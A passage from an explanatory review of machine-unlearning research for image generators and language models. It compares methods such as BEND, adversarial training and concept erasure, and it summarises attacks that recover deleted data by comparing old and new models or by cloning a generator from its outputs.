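Leghettas and Püschel also found a more serious problem on Stable Diffusion. ReTrack's weights are supposed to spread over several similar images, but the compressed pictures have 16,384 numbers each, and in so many dimensions the nearest image is so much nearer than the next that it gets most of the weight. They calculated that the effective number of images sharing the weight was 1.00 for the first 400 of the 1,000 noise levels and only about 1.4 at the last. ReTrack was therefore redirecting each memorised picture to a single other picture, the most similar one. This substitute had an average SSCD of 0.36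 to the memorised image, and for 10 of the 48 images tested it was above 0.5, which some researchers already count as copying.

### Removing 48 images with one model

Leghettas and Püschel developed BEND in response. It keeps ReTrack's noisy forget images but replaces the single neighbour with the mean of many images. For each memorised caption, they took the pictures the original model had generated that were not copies, 66 on average, and trained the model towards their mean. However, averaging that many pictures produces a blur, so a model trained to match the mean in every detail learns to generate blurry images.

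Their remedy was to change how the loss counts errors. BEND splits the prediction error into spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine texture, and weights them differently:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k w\big(t,b(k)\big)\,|\hat u_k|^2$$

Here $\hat u_k$ is the part of the error at frequency $k$, $b(k)$ is one of seven frequency bands, and $w$ is the weight of that band at noise level $t$. All losses of this kind are Bregman divergences and have the same ideal solution, but the weights determine which errors training corrects first. The order matters because BEND trains for only 24 steps and never gets near that solution.

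Leghettas and Püschel found the weights by trial and error. They ran the unlearning with one set of weights, scored the resulting pictures for copying, quality and match to the prompt, then adjusted the weights and repeated the process. To avoid tuning on the test images, they split the 48 images in half and unlearned each half with the weights found on the other. Both searches sharply reduced the weight of the two finest bands. With those weights, the model learned the general composition of the average picture and generated the sharp detail itself.

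The table compares BEND with earlier methods on all 48 images. CLIP-IQA scores how good a picture looks, regardless of the prompt, and the last column measures how well the picture matches the prompt. Higher is better for both.

| Method | SSCD to the memorised image | CLIP-IQA | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.287 |
| Further training on other images | 0.396 | 0.700 | 0.276 |
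| Training to do badly on the image | 0.015 | 0.319 | 0.129 |
| SISS | 0.223 | 0.638 | 0.263 |
| ReTrack, a separate model per image | 0.120 | 0.685 | 0.259 |
| ReTrack, one model, images in turn | 0.110 | 0.676 | 0.241 |
| ReTrack, one model, images together | 0.094 | 0.636 | 0.248 |
| BEND, one model, images together | 0.084 | 0.811 | 0.246 |

BEND improves on ReTrack mainly in picture quality. ReTrack trained on all the images together left visibly degraded pictures for 8 to 18 of the 48 prompts, depending on the run, while BEND did so for at most one. BEND's SSCD is not significantly lower than ReTrack's, and both are around 0.1, the score for unrelated pictures on this benchmark. BEND needs both of its changes. Using the average picture with the ordinary loss gave an SSCD of 0.068 but blurred the results. Using ReTrack's single neighbour with a loss that ignores the two finest bands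 gave sharp pictures but raised the SSCD to 0.172.

BEND weakens the match between picture and prompt about as much as ReTrack does. When it fails, it tends to draw a sharp picture of the wrong thing, which scores well on CLIP-IQA. But the damage seems limited to the area around the removed images. On 1,000 ordinary captions, Leghettas and Püschel could not distinguish BEND's pictures from the original model's by their overall statistics.

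A few failures don't show in the averages. Two or three of the 48 images stayed more similar to the model's output than the ordinary pictures for the same prompt had been, and in one of three runs, one generated picture was still a copy.

BEND is the best current method for stopping 48 known images from appearing in ordinary use, but this doesn't establish that the images are gone from the weights. Leghettas and Püschel tried reworded prompts, which gave an SSCD of 0.098, and further training, which brought back up to eight of the images. They did not search for adversarial embeddings, so their results leave open what DoRI would recover. BEND also doesn't aim to match the retrained reference exactly, because it suppresses even near-copies that the reference might still generate.

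One of Leghettas and Püschel's comparisons supports the argument that weak objectives caused the earlier failures. They tested a scheme that Park and Park had designed for a different kind of unlearning. It applies the forgetting only to broad shapes and only at high noise levels. In their tests, the generator still reproduced 27 to 41 of the 48 images when given the images' own captions. Leghettas and Püschel suspect that the images returned through the lower noise levels, where the forgetting had not been applied.

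### Building a new generator without the forget set

Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, use the old model as a teacher to train a new generator that never learns to produce the forget set. The new generator makes a picture in one step instead of the teacher's many. The method needs the teacher and examples of what to forget, but none of the images to be kept.

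Suppose a share $\pi$ of the teacher's training data belongs to the forget set, with distribution $p_F$, and the rest has distribution $p_R$. The method mixes forget images with the new generator's own pictures, $p_\theta$, and trains the generator until the mixture matches what the teacher learned:

$$\rho\,p_F+(1-\rho)\,p_\theta=\pi\,p_F+(1-\pi)\,p_R$$

If $\rho=\pi$, the forget images are already fully accounted for, so the generator must produce only the remaining data for the equation to hold. Training compares the two sides by fitting a helper network to the mixture and adjusting the generator until the helper's outputs match the teacher's.

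Leonov and colleagues removed two digits from MNIST models, and cars and trucks from CIFAR-10 models. Each class made up roughly a tenth of the teacher's pictures before removal and 1.25% or less afterward. The better CIFAR-10 generator had an FID of 3.15, close to the 2.82 of a generator distilled from a teacher trained without the two classes.

The mathematical guarantee is stronger than the practical result. With flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, the CIFAR-10 generator worked best with $\rho=0.6$, although the forgotten classes were only a fifth of the data. In long training runs of this kind, the forgotten classes began to return after about 20,000 updates, so the developer has to stop training at the right time. Leonov and colleagues measured only how often a classifier recognised the forgotten classes in ordinary output, and they ran no attack. The generator can also start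 from the teacher's weights, but then it isn't really a fresh network. This method also differs from distilling an already unlearned model into a fresh one.

### Training against the attack

The best evidence that a memorised image can be removed comes from Kowalczuk and colleagues, whose paper also showed how often removal fails. They reasoned that if triggers for an image lie almost everywhere among the text embeddings, unlearning has to keep finding new triggers and training the model against them. This is adversarial training, a standard way of making classifiers resistant to manipulated inputs.

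Their repair begins by creating surrogate images. They give the memorised captions to a pruned model, which draws pictures with similar content and style that are not copies. They use several surrogates for each image so that the model does not simply memorise a new picture in place of the old one. During fine-tuning they repeatedly run DoRI on the current model to find embeddings $y_{\text{adv}}$ that still produce the memorised image. They then train the model to denoise a noisy surrogate $\tilde x_t$ correctly when it receives one of these embeddings:

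$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}}=\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,\,t,\,y_{\text{adv}})\big\|^2$$

An embedding that used to produce the photograph now produces a surrogate image. At the same time, ordinary training on pictures the model had not memorised protects its general ability.

Once Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been repaired with five passes through the data, new DoRI searches recovered only 2% of the images. The average SSCD under attack was 0.36, lower than the 0.48 DoRI reaches on training images that the original model had never memorised. By this measure, the repaired model was no better at producing the removed images than unmemorised ones. With the same settings, DoRI recovered 6% of the images on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Picture quality did not suffer, and FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61.

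A search that recovered 99% of the images after NeMo found almost nothing after the repair, and the model could still generate images. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlearning can only hide images. The repair changed all the model's weights. When Kowalczuk and colleagues instead trained only a small set of added weights (a common shortcut called LoRA), the method failed to remove the images, which fits the view that the extent of the change matters.

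A large gap in the evidence is that the renewed attack was the same kind of search that had supplied the training examples, and adversarial training usually works best against the attack it trains on. An attacker who controls the starting noise, or who gives the model a half-finished picture, would be using a different attack. The repair also works only for images that the developer knows the model has memorised and has a copy of.

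### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

Removing a concept appears to be harder than removing a photograph, and it has greater drawbacks. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two possible effects of erasure. The model may *avoid* the concept, so that the prompt steers it elsewhere although it can still draw the concept. Or erasure may *destroy* the concept, making pictures of it improbable however the model is steered. When the concept is destroyed, the model still follows the prompt as far as it can and produces something similar.

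To find out which methods do which, Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Several of these researchers had helped develop some of the seven. UCE uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention weights so that the concept's name produces something else, and RECE repeats such an edit for embeddings that still produce the concept. Erased Stable Diffusion comes in two versions, one of which changes only the cross-attention layers. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept and then trains the model against them, much as the DoRI repair does for single images. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on the concept.

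The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. The second column uses textual inversion, the learned-word attack of Pham and colleagues. For the last column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest.

| Method | Erased concept, learned word | Unrelated concepts | Erased concept, finished from step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% | 62.1% |
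| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention only | 65.9% | 71.3% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% | 45.4% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, full version | 31.8% | 70.4% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 60.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% | 3.2% |

When prompted with the concept's name, all seven models looked successful, with accuracies between 0% and 4.4%. Prompting with the learned word showed that UCE had barely removed anything. STEREO, the task vector and gradient ascent resisted this attack but were much worse at drawing unrelated things. No method in the table combined strong resistance with accuracy above about 60% on unrelated concepts. General damage can't explain all of the resistance, because STEREO still drew unrelated concepts recognisably about half the time, but the erased one only 6% of the time.

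Removing a concept probably does more damage to a model than removing a single image, because a concept shares so much with related concepts. A model can lose one photograph of a church and still draw other churches just as well, but losing churches altogether affects how it draws towers, windows and town squares. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also affect Edvard Munch's, and they don't think the field has settled what an ideal method should do. The contrast with the DoRI repair, which improved FID, is suggestive but inexact, because FID and classifier accuracy measure different kinds of damage.

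Their other probes gave mixed results for the robust methods. STEREO looks thorough under textual inversion. When the original model drew the first five steps of an image, STEREO's model completed the concept 3.2% of the time, but the rate rose to 21.2% when the original model drew the first ten. STEREO may have removed much of the model's ability to begin such a picture but less of its ability to finish one. The task-vector model resisted both textual inversion and the partly drawn images, but when Lu and colleagues masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, it filled the gap with a recognisable continuation.

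Another attack added extra noise after each denoising step, which lets generation deviate further from its usual path, and kept the best of several attempts. It was weaker on average, recovering the erased concept in only 1.1% of cases for STEREO and 2.7% for gradient ascent. But it sometimes brought back a church when both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed, so the failure of any single attack was not enough to establish that a concept was gone.

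The half-finished pictures are of little use to an attacker, since anyone who can run the original model for ten steps can run it for fifty. They are more useful for testing what remains in the weights. The face experiments with data-point unlearning are the same type of test, since they start from a noisy copy of the face. Leghettas and Püschel ran this test on ten faces and got an average SSCD of 0.30 after BEND and 0.39 after ReTrack. Results for individual faces ranged from 0.14 to 0.70, so with that much of the picture supplied, at least one supposedly forgotten face still reached the usual threshold for a copy.

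## The case that deletion itself gives the data away

Both sides of that dispute look for the deleted image in the unlearned model. Someone who also has the original model can compare the two, and the difference may reveal the image even if the unlearned model contains no trace of it. On this view, better unlearning does not solve the problem, because even a model retrained from scratch without the image differs from the original in a way that depends on what the developer left out.

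### Subtracting one model from another

Deleting data can reveal it even when no neural network is involved, as a simple average shows. A clinic publishes the average of five patients' test results, which is 12. One patient withdraws, and the clinic publishes the new average, 10. The five results added up to 5 × 12 = 60 and the remaining four add up to 4 × 10 = 40, so the patient who withdrew had a result of 20. Neither average reveals this by itself. The deletion was still perfect, since 10 is the average the clinic would have published if that patient had never taken part.

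The attacker does need to know how many results there were and how many the clinic deleted. Deleting several at once also gives some protection. If two patients had withdrawn and the remaining three results averaged 10, the attacker could work out only that the two missing results added up to 30, which could mean 10 and 20 or 14 and 16.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that linear regression leaks in much the same way. Let $\beta^+$ be the model's weights before the deletion and $\beta^-$ its weights after retraining without one person's data $x$. Then

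$$C(\beta^+-\beta^-)=\alpha x$$

Here $C$ is a matrix that describes how the features vary together in the training data, and $\alpha$ is a single number. An attacker without the training data can estimate $C$ from similar public data, then multiply the weight difference by $C$ to get all of the person's features up to a common scale. Regression models usually include a constant feature that always equals 1, which the attacker can use to find the scale.

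Bertran and colleagues retrained the model in full for every deletion, so their attack does not exploit a flaw in the unlearning. In their tests, membership inference on a single regression model of income data did little better than guessing, but comparing the versions from before and after a deletion can reveal the deleted person's whole record.

For other kinds of model, the relation is only approximate. The weight difference, corrected for the curvature of the loss, is close to the gradient of the loss on the deleted example. Bertran and colleagues used that gradient to reconstruct handwritten digits, items of clothing and small CIFAR-10 photographs from the training data of simple classifiers.

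Large networks are harder to attack than regression models. Regression gives the same weights every time on the same data, but training a large network involves random choices, so two runs end with different weights. Much of the difference between an original network and a retrained one may therefore be unrelated to the deleted image. When a developer removes many images together, their gradients also mix, which makes each image harder to recover.

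### Recovering a deleted image from a classifier

In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) present what they describe as the first attacks of this kind on deep networks. In their scenario, the attacker is a company that hosts an image classifier for its developer. The company receives the weights before and after a deletion, but it has no training data and doesn't know which unlearning method the developer used.

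The attack treats the weight difference as an estimate $g^*$ of the deleted image's gradient. It then adjusts a made-up image $x'$ until that image produces a gradient in nearly the same direction:

$$\min_{x'}\;-\cos\!\big(\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),y),\;g^*\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the original classifier $f_\theta$ for the label $y$, and TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the result from turning into noise. Matching only the direction makes sense because the attacker doesn't know how large a step the developer took. Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the label, but they got similar results when the attacker had to search for it.

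They trained classifiers on most of a dataset, fine-tuned them on the rest, and deleted one image from the fine-tuning data. When they deleted it with a single gradient step, the attack recovered the image clearly enough to identify the object. When they instead repeated the fine-tuning without the image, the attack mostly failed, producing some recognisable objects only when the fine-tuning set had between 4 and 16 images.

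Deleting 128 images in one step also gave considerable protection against reconstruction. Hu and colleagues selected five readable results from that test to show, and in one of them only a cat's eye is recognisable. The attack is still blind reconstruction, but it works best when one image is deleted and the weights change very little.

A customer who could only query the two classifiers learned less, recovering the label of the deleted images but not the images themselves. Hu and colleagues constructed ten test inputs for each of ten classes and looked for the class in which the new model had lost the most confidence. When the developer removed all of one class's roughly 50 fine-tuning images, this method identified the class in ten of ten cases after approximate unlearning and in nine after retraining. When the developer removed only about five of the images, it identified the class in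 nine cases after approximate unlearning and in three after retraining.

Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, extended the attack to methods that train on the images to be kept while forgetting others. The weight change $\Delta\theta$ is then a mixture:

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\eta\,(g_r-\alpha g_f)$$

The gradient $g_r$ comes from the kept images, $g_f$ comes from the forgotten one, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ scale them. Inverting the whole weight change, which mixes the two gradients, gave poor reconstructions. Maheri and colleagues used a small sample of similar data to estimate which gradient directions are still active in the unlearned model, removed those directions from the weight change, and inverted the rest. This improved the reconstructions, but the attacker needed such data and detailed knowledge of the unlearning method.

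Maheri and colleagues trace the leak to two causes: forgotten images with large gradients, and unlearned weights that stay close to the original ones. The second cause is a problem for unlearning methods that change the weights only slightly. DoRI showed that such edits can leave an image in the new weights, and according to Maheri and colleagues, a small change also gives a clearer signal to someone who has both versions of the model.

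Their defence uses the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function. It moves the model to a distant set that gives almost the same predictions, which hides the change caused by the deletion. Attackers who had both sets of weights and tried to tell forgotten images from unseen ones lost up to 92% of their advantage over guessing.

Hu and colleagues concluded that defences reduce accuracy too much, but their own results include an exception. Training the unlearned model further on 100 additional images blurred the recovered pictures and, at a suitable learning rate, made the model slightly more accurate on average than it was without the defence.

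### Extrapolating between two diffusion models

The closest experiment on image generators involves images that a developer added to a model rather than removed. People often fine-tune a public diffusion model on a few pictures of a person, object or style and then share the result. FineXtract, the attack in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, compares the public model with the fine-tuned one to recover those pictures.

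The method assumes that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from what it generated before, $p_\theta$, towards the distribution $q$ of the new pictures:

$$p_{\theta'}(x)\propto p_\theta(x)^{1-\lambda}\,q(x)^{\lambda}$$

Longer training means a larger $\lambda$. If the assumption holds, an attacker can continue in the same direction and estimate the noise that a model of the new pictures alone would predict:

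$$\epsilon_q=\epsilon_{\theta'}+(w-1)(\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon_\theta),\qquad w=1/\lambda$$

For example, if fine-tuning took the model halfway, $w$ is 2, and the attacker adds the difference between the two predictions once more. The sampler uses this extrapolated prediction at every denoising step. When the attacker has a caption, a variant compares the fine-tuned model's prediction for that caption with the public model's prediction without a caption.

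The attacker generates 50 pictures for every training picture and groups them by SSCD similarity. The attacker raises the similarity threshold until there are as many groups as training pictures, then keeps the most central picture of each group. The table shows the share of training pictures recovered at an SSCD above 0.7. Guidance, in the third column, is the usual way to exaggerate a caption's effect, and it requires only the fine-tuned model. DreamBooth, unlike LoRA, trains most of the model's own weights.

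| Training pictures and method | Fine-tuned model, plain sampling | Fine-tuned model with guidance | Both models (FineXtract) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, DreamBooth | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| Objects, LoRA | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Paintings, DreamBooth | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Paintings, LoRA | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Models shared online, DreamBooth | 0% | 4% | 13% |
| Models shared online, LoRA | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The paper's summary figure of about 20% is closer to the results at the looser threshold of 0.6 than to these. Even so, this is blind reconstruction from a diffusion model, and the second model clearly helps. The attacker had the captions and, in effect, knew the number of pictures. Being given the captions matters less than one might expect, because the attacker can recover part of them from the changed weights.

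The main limit is scale. Each fine-tuning set contained four to six photographs of an object or ten paintings by one artist, and success fell as the sets grew. A few pictures can influence a short fine-tuning run far more than one picture could influence the original training of Stable Diffusion.

### Extrapolating backwards to deleted data

Two of the three researchers behind FineXtract then reversed it for language models. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, treated unlearning as fine-tuning in reverse. If the new model had trained on the deleted text, it would have become something like the old one, so extrapolating from the new model through the old one should lead towards the deleted text. For the next word $v$, with $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ for the two models' predictions, the attack computes

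$$\log q(v)=\log p_{\text{new}}(v)+w\,\big[\log p_{\text{old}}(v)-\log p_{\text{new}}(v)\big]$$

Suppose the old model gives one word a probability of 0.3 and another 0.2, so it would choose the first. The new model still gives the first word 0.3 but gives the second only 0.05. With $w=2$, the score $q$ is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, which is 0.3 for the first word and 0.8 for the second, so the attacker chooses the second. To prevent nonsense, the attack ignores words with extremely low probability under the old model. *Contrastive decoding* and *classifier-free guidance* use the same arithmetic, which, according to *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), has been rediscovered under many names.

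Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on three collections of text, then repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the data deleted. They gave the attacker the first part of each deleted passage, or the question in a question-and-answer pair, and counted how often the attack reproduced the rest.

| Model and text | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, news | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
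| Phi-1.5, invented biographies | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Phi-1.5, biology papers | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, news | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, invented biographies | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, biology papers | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

In a further test with synthetic medical records, the attacker extracted 14% of the deleted records from the old model alone and 21% by comparing the old and new models. The attacker extracted none from the new model alone. The developer had therefore removed the records successfully, but the removal still helped the attacker extract more of them.

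Retraining protected the images in Hu and colleagues' experiments quite well, but in Wu and colleagues' experiments it leaked more than approximate unlearning did. With the approximate methods, comparing the models from before and after unlearning raised extraction of the biographies only from 7.0% to between 7.3% and 9.0%. The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues' attack compares the models' weights, while Wu and colleagues' attack compares their predictions. Random choices in training can change the weights a great deal and the predictions very little, so they disrupt an attack on the weights more than one on the predictions. Approximate unlearning often damages the new model's predictions in general, which obscures the changes that come from the deleted text.

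The same reversal is easy to write for a diffusion model. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $\theta_u$ for the unlearned ones, the attacker would sample using

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)=\epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t,t)+w\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t,t)\big],\qquad w>1$$

At $w=0$ the formula gives the unlearned model, and at $w=1$ it gives the original. Above 1, it exaggerates the ways the original differs from the unlearned model. The formula is an inference from the two attacks, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on an unlearned image generator.

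It might not work well. Methods such as ReTrack and BEND train the model towards substitute pictures, so the extrapolation would lead away from the substitutes as well as towards the removed image. FineXtract produced unrealistic pictures when $w$ was too high, and the right value depends on training details the attacker may not know. If the forget set is one image from a huge collection, the useful part of the difference might be too small to find.

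*UNO* (2025), which presents an unlearning method for image generators, reports membership inference on original and unlearned generators, using the loss on each image. Unlearning did not noticeably increase the leak, and the best such attacker would have been right about 53% of the time. But this attack examined each model separately, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could learn by comparing them.

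### Naming what a developer erased

An attacker who downloads an unlearned model may not know which concepts the developer erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to identify them from the weights. The method, TRACER, requires the original model, the unlearned model and a list of candidate words that includes the erased concepts. It works without information about the unlearning method or the number of erased concepts, and without generating any images.

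To erase "church", a developer has to change how some layers respond to the internal signal for that word while leaving their response to other words much as it was. Suppose the developer changed a layer's weights by $\Delta W$. For a word whose signal in that layer is $e$, the size of the changed response is

$$\|\Delta W e\|^2=e^\top(\Delta W^\top\Delta W)\,e$$

TRACER combines the matrices $\Delta W^\top\Delta W$ from all the changed layers into what Deng and colleagues call a footprint. It also reduces what the word signals have in common, because otherwise some words would score highly whatever the developer had erased. Then it picks the word that best accounts for the footprint, subtracts that word's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. Once it has found all the erased concepts, no remaining word stands out, so its confidence drops and it stops.

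Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on twelve erasure methods in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with up to 20 objects erased together. They counted a result as correct only if TRACER identified every erased object and nothing else. TRACER was correct every time for ten of the methods and at least 94% of the time for the other two. It did about as well on two newer image generators and on artists' styles, and its lowest score on video generators was 90%. The twelve methods included STEREO, which had resisted the learned-word attack much better than most, so making a concept hard to revive does not hide which concept was erased.

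A more obvious approach is to generate pictures of every candidate concept with both models and see which concepts the unlearned model draws worse. Deng and colleagues tried this on models from which Erased Stable Diffusion had removed five concepts. It found only 16% of the removed concepts, even with their number supplied, because erasing one concept also damages related ones. TRACER found all the removed concepts in seconds.

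The perfect scores call for some caution. For one method with five erased objects, the paper reports identifying the exact set in 100% of cases but the correct number of objects in only 98%, and both figures can't be true of the same tests. Every target was also on the candidate list, which normally contained 1,000 names for objects. Deng and colleagues left out faces because the methods they tried damaged the models too broadly, although privacy requests are likely to concern faces. They tested objects and styles, so it is unknown whether a similar footprint would identify the caption of a single removed photograph.

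TRACER recovers the names of erased concepts but no training images. An attacker who learns that a developer erased "church" has no training photograph of a church, but knows which concept to try to restore.

### What an attacker gains from the comparison

One objection is that this view assumes the attacker kept the old checkpoint. Such an attacker may be able to extract the image directly from that checkpoint, without comparing the old and unlearned models.

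For strongly memorised images, this reply is largely right. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced nearly all of the verbatim-memorised images in the DoRI experiments from their captions alone, so a comparison could add little. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in text, where their comparison added less when the old model had memorised its data more thoroughly.

The comparison is more useful for images that the old model learned only partly. In the news experiment with Phi-1.5, the comparison more than doubled the number of passages recovered, and FineXtract did better with two models than with one. It might help most with images that the old model never reproduces, which make up nearly all of its training data. Bertran and colleagues demonstrated such a case with regression. If their result extended to image generators, a photographer could expose a picture by asking a developer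 to delete it. No experiment has shown this for a large diffusion model, and random variation between training runs makes it unlikely after full retraining.

The comparison can also reveal who or what the developer wanted to remove. Deng and colleagues give the example of a provider that erases a few people's identities for privacy reasons. The old model may be able to draw thousands of people, but only the difference between the old and new models shows which of them later asked for protection.

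Withdrawing the old checkpoint gives only partial protection. For language models, Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker doesn't need the old model's weights if they saved its word probabilities during an earlier attempt. The equivalent for an image generator is its noise predictions, which a service that returns only finished pictures doesn't give its customers. The attack in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) doesn't need the old model at all, because it compares an unlearned classifier with models that the attacker trains, but it infers only which class the developer removed.

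A developer can also avoid publishing a new version after every request. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that deleting many images together and training on some new ones would make individual images harder to recover. But someone who requests a deletion may not want to wait for others, and *UnlearnShield* (2026) notes that defences which mix several samples don't suit the removal of a single image. New data may not help much against attacks on predictions. When Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, their attack became only slightly less successful.

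## Whether a copy of the generator inherits what was unlearned

Customers of a paid image service usually can't compare two checkpoints because they never receive the weights, but they can save the service's pictures and train a new generator on them. If the developer has unlearned a photograph, this clone may contain it. That matters to whoever asked for the deletion, because the developer can't control other people's clones.

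### Cloning a GAN from its pictures

*Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Hailong Hu and Jun Pang, is the founding study of this attack. They trained two kinds of GAN, the stronger PGGAN and the weaker SNGAN, on about 200,000 celebrity faces and, separately, on 126,000 photographs of churches. To attack each GAN, they fed it 50,000 lists of random numbers, saved the resulting pictures and trained a new GAN on them. The attacker didn't need to know the target's design, and drawing the random numbers from the wrong distribution made no real difference.

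Hu and Pang scored each clone on accuracy and fidelity, the two goals of extraction. Let $p_r$ be the distribution of the real training images, $p_g$ that of the target's pictures and $\tilde p_g$ that of the clone's pictures:

$$\text{accuracy}=\mathrm{FID}(\tilde p_g,\,p_g),\qquad \text{fidelity}=\mathrm{FID}(\tilde p_g,\,p_r)$$

Despite the names, lower is better for both. These are the results for faces after 50,000 queries:

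| Target | Clone | Accuracy | Fidelity | Target's own FID to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 | 3.40 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 | 3.40 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 | 7.60 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 | 7.60 |

The best clone matched its target closely, although it had trained on only a quarter as many pictures. But every clone was further from the real faces than its target was. Increasing the number of queries from 50,000 to 90,000 improved the best clone's fidelity only slightly, from 4.93 to 4.44.

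Part of the gap comes from unusual pictures. Hu and Pang sorted the faces into 30 groups by their features and counted how often each model produced each group. Groups that were rare in the training data were rarer in the target's output and rarer still in the clone's. Cloning might therefore lose an unusual photograph even without unlearning, although this result is about groups of similar faces, which are much broader than one memorised image.

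An attacker needs another source of information to get closer to the training data. Adding 10% of the real training images improved the best clone's fidelity to 4.54, and adding 30% improved it to 3.78, close to the target's own 3.40. This is a risk for unlearning because the attacker's real images might include the one the developer removed, and the clone could then learn it directly.

The target's discriminator is another source. An ideal discriminator gives an image $x$ the score

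$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x)+p_g(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\frac{p_r(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

The ratio on the right measures how much more common an image is in the training data than in the generator's output. An attacker can use it to keep more of the images that the generator produces too rarely and fewer of those it produces too often. Real discriminators are not ideal, so Hu and Pang calibrated the discriminators' scores with 10% of the real images. Training on the filtered images improved fidelity, most clearly for clones of SNGAN.

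They also tried six defences against cloning, all of which alter the pictures customers receive. Two change the random inputs. In linear interpolation, the service picks two of the customer's inputs and returns pictures from points on the line between them, which makes the pictures more alike. Semantic interpolation varies one trait of a face at a time, such as age or hairstyle. The other four change the finished picture by adding random noise, adding noise that makes a classifier label it a goldfish, blurring it slightly or compressing it. All six made the clones worse, but only random noise and semantic interpolation worked consistently as the number of queries grew.

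Honest customers get the altered pictures too, and an attacker may be able to remove the noise. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe the same conflict between protection and usefulness for machine-learning services in general, and add that providers can watch for suspicious patterns of queries. Hu and Pang saw little that a developer could do against an attacker who wants only the target's output, except limit the number of queries.

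### Training on a proprietary generator's images

*Model Extraction and Defenses* dealt only with GANs, and four years later the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) still found a lack of research on extracting diffusion models. Meanwhile, training on generated images has become common. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists synthetic data distillation among the causes of recent progress in image generation.

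Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, openly trained a model on images from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They collected 91,000 samples, about half generated from text and half edited from existing pictures, and fine-tuned the open model Janus-Pro on them to produce Janus-4o. Training took six hours on eight graphics processors.

Janus-4o scored 0.80 on GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the right objects, colours and positions, up from 0.76 for Janus-Pro. On DPG-Bench, which uses long and detailed prompts, the score rose from 84.12 to 85.71. Janus-4o also learned to edit pictures, which Janus-Pro could not do, and scored slightly higher than open editing models trained on at least five times as many examples.

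These numbers measure how much the student improved but not how closely it matches GPT-4o, because Chen and colleagues compared Janus-4o with other models and gave no score for GPT-4o on the same tests. Janus-4o is also not strictly a clone, because Janus-Pro had already learned to generate images from other data. Any photograph that Janus-4o reproduced might have come from that earlier training.

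*Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (Koutlis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives a better measure of how close a student diffusion model can get to its teacher. The students start from random weights and train without stored images. The teacher turns pure noise into an image one step at a time, and at each step the student learns to predict the same change as the teacher. On CIFAR-10 with class labels, a student as large as its teacher reached an FID of 2.54, which is 0.75 worse than the same network trained on the real images. On ImageNet the gap was 1.92.

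This method needs the teacher's weights or its predictions at every step, and a customer who receives only finished pictures has neither. Students trained on stored pictures from the teacher did slightly worse, by 0.13 to 0.80 FID. So a fresh student can come close to its teacher's overall quality, although we can infer little about any single image from FID.

### Copies that a deletion doesn't reach

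One view of cloning is that it spreads whatever the generator still produces, and later deletion from the generator won't remove it from the clones. The clearest case is a clone trained before the deletion request, which unlearning the original does not affect. A clone trained afterwards is also a problem if the unlearning was incomplete, because any copies of the deleted images that the generator still produces become training images for the clone.

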